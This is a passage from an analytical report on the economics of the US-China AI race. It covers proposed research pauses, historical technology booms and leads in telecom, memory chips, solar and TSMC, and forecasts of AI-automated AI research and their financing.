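| All research stops once for 90 days | 90 days | 59% | 37% |
| Research continues without AI help for 60–90 days | 30–45 days | 20–30% | 12–18% |
| Repeated 60–90 day waits, until AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | about 2 months | 40% | 25% |
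| Repeated 60–90 day waits, until AI can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | 3.5–5 months | 70–100% | 44–63% |
| Repeated 60-day waits, until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days | 83% | 52% |

A single wait would therefore use up a modest part of the lead, but repeated waits could use up most of it. The two forecasts are not independent, and Lifland's assumes that the rule covers every small improvement from January 2027. A rule that broad would be hard to enforce. The actual loss would be smaller if Chinese developers depended on copying American models, because slower American progress would give them less to copy.

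Anthropic's own measures would cause much shorter delays. Lifland expects 14-day waits to delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, and the six-week pre-training delay to push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

The United States could offset some of the delay by slowing China. By the earlier estimate, cutting off China's access to all the chips it rents abroad would add about two and a half months to the American lead, enough to cover one complete 60-day stop but not Gould and Bostock's 126 days. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls.

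Critics object to the proposal for opposite reasons. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that any slowdown would help China. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate for such a dangerous technology. Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace, particularly when Anthropic is ahead and would benefit from slowing its competitors. A legal requirement enforced by an outside agency would answer part of that objection. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic, although *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had joined Anthropic in asking for strict limits.

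Lifland believes that making advanced AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, and so would probably require an agreement with China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. To get an agreement, Washington may therefore have to give up some of the advantage that its companies have borrowed money to build.

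A waiting period before a developer uses a new model in research would do little immediate harm to lenders, because the developer could still sell the model. Delaying the release would be more expensive. Anthropic's computing commitments average about $106 billion a year until 2030, so it would owe roughly $26 billion over a 90-day delay while earning revenue only from its older models.

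## Earlier investment booms and earlier technological leads

Companies have borrowed heavily to build new technologies before, and countries have won and lost the lead in several of them. American telecom networks, memory chips, solar panels and advanced chipmaking are useful cases to compare with AI. They differ in who paid, how fast the technology spread, whether investors got their money back and whether the leading country stayed ahead. Investors often did well when their country did not, or the reverse.

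### American telecom networks, 1996–2002

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to new competitors, many of which borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. In 2001, telecom companies owed $650 billion, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* That was about 6 percent of US GDP, though some of the borrowers were probably foreign. The $1.1 trillion of public debt that the Fed counts for advanced computing is about 3.5 percent of GDP.

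According to the Dallas Fed (2002), investors expected services such as internet television to create almost unlimited demand for network capacity. Those services did arrive, but later than investors expected. WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate would multiply traffic by about 2,000 and the second by eight. New optical equipment also let each fibre carry far more data, so capacity grew even faster than the amount of cable.

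By June 2001, only 5 percent of the fibre in the ground was in use, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Long-distance capacity was plentiful, but too few homes and offices had fast local connections. Carriers cut prices to attract customers. The Richmond Fed found that the cuts increased traffic but didn't bring in enough revenue to cover running costs and repay the debt.

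Equipment makers had also lent their customers money to buy equipment, which PIMCO argues made demand look more durable than it was. Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised about $8 billion in such financing by 2000. When its customers failed, it lost the loans and future sales. Chipmakers that guarantee the value of their customers' AI chips are taking a similar risk.

Global Crossing, which had laid cables between continents, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, after an accounting fraud, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. Its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. Much of the international network went to foreign buyers. Caslon, an Australian consultancy, cites an OECD estimate that American companies sold more than $30 billion of international telecom infrastructure abroad between 2000 and 2004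 for $4 billion.

The United States kept its lead in internet services after the telecom bust. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007, and cables laid during the boom helped carry their traffic. But the United States lost its lead in telecom equipment. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and by 2012 Huawei was the world's largest equipment maker. The bust was only one cause of Lucent's decline, but it left the company with less money for research just as Huawei was expanding.

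### Memory chips, from the 1970s to today

American companies' share of the market for DRAM, the working memory of computers, fell from 70 to 20 percent between 1978 and 1986. Japanese companies' share rose from under 30 to about 75 percent, according to Irwin's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996).

Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, explains how Japanese companies caught up with American ones in memory chips. For years, whenever they came close to matching an American chip, American companies released one with four times the capacity. In the late 1970s, the Japanese companies began developing the current and next generations at the same time, and by 1979 they had drawn level. They also concentrated on manufacturing. When Hewlett-Packard compared chips from six suppliers in 1980, those from the best American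 supplier had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one.

From 1973 to 1978, Japanese chipmakers invested 17.8 percent of their sales in plant and equipment, compared with 12 percent for American chipmakers. Most of the Japanese chipmakers were divisions of large electronics groups, which could support them in a slump with profits from other products. Irwin adds that their close ties to banks probably helped too. He considers the Japanese government's role greatly exaggerated, while Shin gives more weight to cheap credit and protection from imports.

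In 1985 demand for computers slowed and the market for memory chips shrank by 60 percent. Every American company that sold DRAM on the open market left the business except Texas Instruments and Micron. Irwin reports that lost market share explained only a quarter of the fall in American companies' revenue that year, and weak demand explained the rest. Japanese companies had similar losses but stayed in the market.

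South Korean companies then overtook Japanese ones in memory chips. Samsung sold its first DRAM in 1984, five years after the leaders had developed the same type of chip. A government research institute had advised that a country needed more than 100 million people and an income of over $10,000 a head to support a chip industry, and South Korea had neither. Samsung went ahead with money from its other businesses. Between 1987 and 1992 it invested 40 percent of its chip revenue, about twice the industry average. It was also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan set minimum DRAM prices, which gave newcomers time to earn back their investment.

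Samsung also gained by investing in downturns. Around 1990, chipmakers had to decide whether to move from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers, the silicon discs they cut into chips. By Shin's figures, an 8-inch plant cost 1.4 times as much per wafer but was 1.8 times as productive, so each chip needed 22 percent less investment. Equipment makers were short of orders and gave Samsung a discount, which raised the saving to 33 percent. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992 and repeated the strategy with 12-inch wafers a few years later.

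South Korea's second memory maker, Hynix, survived only because its creditors extended loans and swapped debt for shares in 2001 and 2002. Japan's last large DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it.

South Korea still leads the DRAM market. DRAM sales exceeded $192 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). 박 (2026) reports in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* that Samsung had 37.8 percent of the market, SK Hynix 28.7 percent and Micron 20.6 percent.

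China's CXMT may be starting a third round. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that its share of the DRAM market rose from 5 to 9 percent in a year and that its gross margin was 89.5 percent. The AI boom is therefore helping to pay for the Chinese memory industry's expansion. *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that most major new memory factories won't start production until 2028, so prices should stay high through 2027. But CXMT's share fell slightly in the latest quarter and may fall further as its rivals ship a new generation of high-bandwidth memory. CXMT also can't buy foreign equipment as freely as South Korean companies could, which still imported 97 percent of theirs in 1989.

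The American chip industry recovered without winning back the memory market. Irwin thinks it did well to move from memory to microprocessors and specialised chips, where design mattered more.

### Solar panels, from about 2004

Bell Labs built the first practical silicon solar cell in New Jersey in 1954. In 2004, Japan made about half of the world's cells and China only a few percent, while Germany was creating the largest market. A German law that year guaranteed owners of small rooftop systems more than 57 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, about three times what households paid for electricity. Electricity customers covered the cost through their bills.

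Chinese companies built factories to supply this market. They bought complete production lines from Western equipment makers, so they didn't have to develop the technology themselves. Foreign shareholders provided some of the early money. Suntech, the best-known Chinese maker, raised about $400 million in New York in December 2005. Chinese banks later provided much more. In 2010 the state-owned China Development Bank offered the largest manufacturers about $30 billion of credit, though they didn't use all of it. By 2011 China was making more than half of the world's solar cells.

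The solar industry had built far too many factories, and panel prices fell by about 80 percent between 2008 and 2012. Solyndra, an American company with a $535 million federal loan guarantee, went bankrupt in 2011. Germany's Q-Cells, the world's largest cell maker in 2008, followed in 2012. Chinese investors lost money too. Suntech defaulted on $541 million of bonds in 2013, but another Chinese company bought its main factories and kept them running.

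China's lead kept growing. In 2022 the International Energy Agency put its share of every stage of solar panel manufacturing at more than 80 percent. The agency found that China had invested more than $50 billion in new production capacity since 2011, ten times as much as Europe. But this lead hasn't made Chinese manufacturers reliably profitable. LONGi, one of the largest, lost about $1.2 billion in 2024.

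Patient finance can therefore win a lead without earning a good return, provided that somebody keeps covering the losses. First Solar, the main surviving American solar manufacturer, instead relied on a different material and its own production process, which rivals have found hard to copy. It earned about $1.3 billion in 2024, though American tax credits accounted for much of that.

### TSMC and the machines it depends on

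Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. Taiwan's government provided 48 percent of its starting capital in 1987, the Dutch electronics company Philips about 28 percent, and Taiwanese investors the rest. According to K-Developedia, a South Korean archive on economic development, making other companies' designs let TSMC focus on technical excellence in production.

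Like Samsung, TSMC expanded when others were cautious. Its founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive during the 2009 recession and raised capital expenditure from $2.7 billion that year to $5.9 billion in 2010. By 2024 it was investing about $30 billion a year, roughly half of its cash from operations, so it could fund its expansion without much borrowing. In mid-2025 it had about 70 percent of the market for contract chipmaking and a much larger share of the most advanced chips.

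The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, for around €200 million each. They took about two decades to develop. In 2012, long before the machines were ready for mass production, Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to pay ASML €3.85 billion for shares and €1.38 billion towards its research. ASML's Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, never brought out a rival machine. Shareholders who kept their ASML shares did very well, since the three customers had paid about €40 a share and the price stayed above €600 throughout 2024.

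The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has used older machines to make chips comparable to those that TSMC began mass-producing in 2018, but it was about four years behind and had a higher failure rate. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but it hadn't yet produced usable chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for producing them.

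A single equipment supplier protects a leader only from rivals who can't buy from that supplier. Intel had spent more on the supplier ASML than TSMC and Samsung combined, and had large profits and decades of experience. It still lost its manufacturing lead to TSMC around 2018, after its next production process arrived about three years late. In 2018 GlobalFoundries, a competitor owned by Abu Dhabi's state investment fund, stopped trying to make the most advanced chips because of the cost. So even a very rich and patient owner may decide that catching up isn't worth the price.

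### How long technologies take to spread

These four cases are all dramatic, so they may not be typical. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. It estimated adoption dates from how use grew. In its model, the growth that comes from adding new versions of a technology is fastest just after a country adopts it and then slows, so the bend in the curve of use over time shows roughly when adoption began.

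The lags vary widely around the average. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation and differences between countries explained 18 percent. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
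|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Solar power spread slowly because it was too expensive for most uses until Chinese manufacturers and others brought down the price. The lags for the newest technologies are less certain because they are based on usable estimates for fewer countries.

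Competitors also arrive sooner than they used to. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) covers 46 new products in the United States. The average time before later competitors began to enter a market fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products from 1967 to 1986. A Chinese lag of months in AI would be short even by that standard, but it would fit the long trend.

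Starting to use a technology is much easier than making it or using it as much as the leader does. A country can have a 4G network within two years using only imported equipment. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries now adopt technologies almost as soon as rich ones, but the gap in how widely they eventually use them has grown. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) estimated that gaps in use between countries shrink by 4 percent a year, a rate that halves them in about 17 years. Convergence has been three times as fast, however, for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

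If AI follows this pattern, the American lead in computing power will outlast the lead in models.

### Why some leads lasted

Samsung and TSMC kept their leads because rivals could buy similar machines but not the skill of mass-producing each new generation of chips quickly and with few faults. Shin attributes Samsung's speed partly to having its designers and production engineers work together at one site. High profits then paid for the next generation. Solar manufacturers had much less of an advantage to protect, because a newcomer could buy a complete production line.

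The parts of the AI industry meet the conditions for a lasting lead to very different degrees.

| Condition | AI models | AI chips | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that is hard to copy | Only for months | Yes, for years | No |
| A single supplier of key equipment | Only through the chips | Yes, ASML for the most advanced machines | Only through the chips |
| Steady profits to reinvest | Google and Meta have them from other businesses, but OpenAI makes large losses | Yes, at Nvidia and TSMC | Yes at most of the largest cloud companies, no at specialised ones |
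| Patient finance | Shareholders have been patient so far | Less necessary because profits are high | Mixed, because weaker borrowers need new loans every year |

Chips seem to be the safest American advantage, but the United States shares it with its allies. Nvidia designs the chips, while TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan with Dutch machines and mostly South Korean memory. Computing hardware accounts for most of a data centre's cost, so much of the money that American companies borrow to build data centres becomes revenue for chip companies. The chip companies can reinvest their profits in staying ahead even if the borrower fails.

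AI models are more like solar panels or early memory chips, because followers can copy much of what they need and each new generation soon loses its value. In such industries, the lead tends to go to whoever can keep investing through losses. Alphabet and Meta could do so for years, as could Chinese developers with enough state support. OpenAI would depend on its investors' patience, as Hynix did on its creditors'.

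### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The AI boom is most often compared to the telecom boom, but today's largest borrowers are much stronger than WorldCom or Global Crossing because they earn large profits from established businesses. PIMCO expects their investment to grow faster, relative to their assets, than telecom companies' did in the late 1990s, but to take up a smaller share of their operating cash. The comparison fits specialised cloud companies better because, like the telecom companies, they borrow against revenue they haven't yet earned.

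Customers are also using what AI companies build, whereas most American fibre was idle in 2001. Rents for four-year-old AI chips were rising in late 2026, though demand depends heavily on a few developers.

The biggest difference between the telecom boom and the AI boom is how long the equipment lasts. Fibre can carry data for decades, so a company that bought a bankrupt network in 2003 could wait for demand to grow. AI chips probably have about five years of useful life. Only about a third of a data centre's cost goes to long-lasting assets, such as the building and its power equipment. After an AI crash, a buyer would get a cheap site with a valuable grid connection, but would have to spend most of the original cost again within a few years to fill it with new chips.

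## Forecasts of what a lead of a few months could become

If AI chips earn money for only about five years, a lead that depends on them has to pay off quickly. One argument for spending heavily anyway is that AI could take over most AI research and let the leader extend its lead. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026 by the Washington think tank FAI, predicted that automation would expand the effective workforce of each leading American developer from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands.

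### When the feedback accelerates

A better model helps researchers write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so they find better training methods sooner. Those methods produce a better model, which helps with the next round. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress speeds up by itself only if the help from better models outweighs this growing difficulty.

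Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as a condition:

return to research × boost from AI × effect on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which training efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. The faster ideas get harder to find, the lower this return. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The boost from AI is the gain in research productivity from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They roughly estimate this gain at 9 percent. The effect on capability is about 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

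Multiplying the three gives about 0.6, so an extra point of capability leads, through better research, to another 0.6 points, then about 0.35, and so on. The total levels off at about 2.4 points. The boost would have to be at least 15 percent for progress to sustain its own acceleration, though Cunningham and colleagues think the boost has been rising.

The answer depends on how quickly methods become more efficient, which is uncertain. If they become ten times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the return to research is about 2.1, and a boost of just over 7 percent would make the feedback strong enough. The feedback would then already be that strong, unless research effort has also been growing faster than the calculation assumes.

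An acceleration could also stall. If training involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half. Further progress then has to come from the other process. In a summary of the research, METR (2026) lists several such reasons for a stall, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

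### What OpenAI's training record shows

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and a lower loss is better. By the usual definition, a loss of 0.7 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50 percent.

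Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Nine months of recent progress would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

AI-assisted research may explain only part of this. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around when the acceleration began as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was catching up on delayed work, the faster rate might not last.

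The slow period also makes the acceleration look larger than it was. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although reinforcement learning greatly improved the models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. So a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

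Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that the curve can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Loss also can't measure the gap between the US and China until developers in both countries test their models on the same text and correct for differences in how the models divide it.

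### How much of the research AI does

Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding tool, according to Anthropic's figures in *RSI Is the New AGI*. Code output per person has risen eightfold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures exaggerate the effect on research, because researchers also have to choose problems and wait for experiments. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from an eightfold rise in code that coding agents make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

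METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate covers well-defined tasks and came from 11 weeks of work inside the company. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

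Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers.

Anthropic's acceleration may also have a less dramatic explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning at different times. If so, Chinese developers could get it too, and Anthropic's acceleration would be weak evidence on whether a leader can widen its lead. AI is probably speeding up research at the leading American developers, but METR's estimate of 80 percent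 is too uncertain to base a forecast on.

### Whether the side with more chips gains most

If AI researchers need large experiments to test their ideas, the developer with more compute gains most from automation. If good ideas are enough, a follower with fewer chips might keep up.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine whether researchers can substitute for compute. They largely could in the basic model, but not in a second model that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The data don't show which model is right.

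Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought sees METR's findings as evidence against the strongest version of the bottleneck argument. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasons that research became about twice as fast mainly because AI provided more labour, while compute growth didn't accelerate. Compute shortages could still slow research later. Even without a self-sustaining acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

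The side with more chips has an advantage even if experiments matter little, because AI systems that do research also run on chips. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures roughly imply, ten times as much compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast.

Some methods also work only in large training runs. But Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this would slow an acceleration only slightly, given how companies probably measure their progress.

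Data may matter more than algorithms or experiments. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public datasets and model designs from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about 1/300,000 of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3, so the split may differ for frontier models. If the split is similar for those models, an AI that only invents better algorithms would speed up the smaller source of progress. Followers could download the public data but not the data leading developers collect from their customers.

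### When the same lag covers a larger gap

Suppose a follower is six months behind and both developers gain 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier's recent pace. The gap is then seven points. Now suppose AI doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) cites a figure close to this, 29 points a year on Anthropic's version of the index. How the gap changes over the next year depends on when the follower speeds up.

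| Situation | Gap in points | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | 6 months | 6 months |
| After a year, if both speed up at once | 7 | 3 months | 3 months |
| After a year, if the follower speeds up on reaching the leader's starting level | 14 | 6 months | 6 months |
| After a year, if only the leader speeds up | 21 | 9 months | 18 months |

In the third row, the lag is still six months, but the gap in capability has doubled. If five points still correspond to a doubling in task length, the leader's model could handle tasks 2.6 times as long as the follower's at the start and seven times as long a year later. The contrast is even larger in OpenAI's loss figures, where six months of progress reduced loss by 0.011 before 2026 and by 0.078 at the recent rate.

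The lead, measured in time, grows only in the last row, where the follower can't get the same speed-up even after building an equally good model. That could happen if the follower lacked the chips to run enough AI researchers. The outcome in the second row could happen if the follower stole or copied the leader's research tools as soon as they appeared.

### Why a faster leader might not stay ahead

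Theft of a model's weights could erase at once a lead built over months of research. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, would take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about three hours. The thief would still need chips to run the model, so theft would reduce the American lead in models more than the lead in compute.

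Developers also take leaks of ideas seriously. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to protect information that could accelerate competitors. But sharing could speed up the whole field, according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models feedback among several developers. Suppose each of two developers gains a further 0.6 points of improvement from every point of its own and 0.5 from every point of its rival's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because the total of 1.1 exceeds 1. Anything that let China copy American advances might therefore also speed up American progress, provided American developers could learn from Chinese advances.

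A rival government might also try to stop the leader before its lead grew. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead in AI, through cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centres. Such an attack could destroy the lenders' collateral as well as the lead. Beijing could also respond without violence, by giving one developer most of China's chips.

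Even if a leader kept its advantage in research, that advantage might be slow to produce economic or military power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from broad ones that raise economic output. AI could improve very fast at tasks that a computer can check and much more slowly at others. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

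In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more powerful machines. A country with much better AI would still need time to build factories, power stations and weapons, and its rival could use that time to catch up.

### Whether the money would last long enough

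Expert forecasts have moved earlier, but they still differ by more than a decade. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gave a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

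Erdil remains more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

The table compares the forecasts with the low in hyperscalers' free cash flow that Brill expects in 2027 and with the five-year working life of chips bought in 2026.

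| Forecast | Date | What borrowers would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps bring a burst of advances in training methods (Pachocki, according to Lorica) | As early as 2027 | Funding through the year of the cash-flow low |
| AI matches the best AI researchers (Patel) | About 2028 | Funding for about a year beyond the low |
| AI matches the best experts in every field (Patel) | By 2030 | Funding for up to three years beyond the low |
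| AI does 99 percent of AI research and development (Kwa, in February 2026) | About 2032 | A new set of chips |
| Full automation (Erdil's median) | 2040 | Two new sets of chips |

For all but the earliest forecast to come true, the money has to last beyond 2027. Patel's dates fall within the working life of the chips companies are buying now, so those chips could contribute directly to automating research. If Kwa or Erdil is right, the chips will reach the end of their useful lives before automated research arrives. Companies would then have to repay the loans for them from ordinary sales and rents, and would also need to finance replacements.

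The hyperscalers could probably wait until 2030, but OpenAI depends on its investors' patience. Cunningham and colleagues say that AI developers pay for most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect from future models. Forecasts of rapid acceleration therefore help developers raise money for the research that might bring it about. If a few disappointing models made investors doubt those forecasts, OpenAI could run short of money years before anyone knew whether the forecasts were right.
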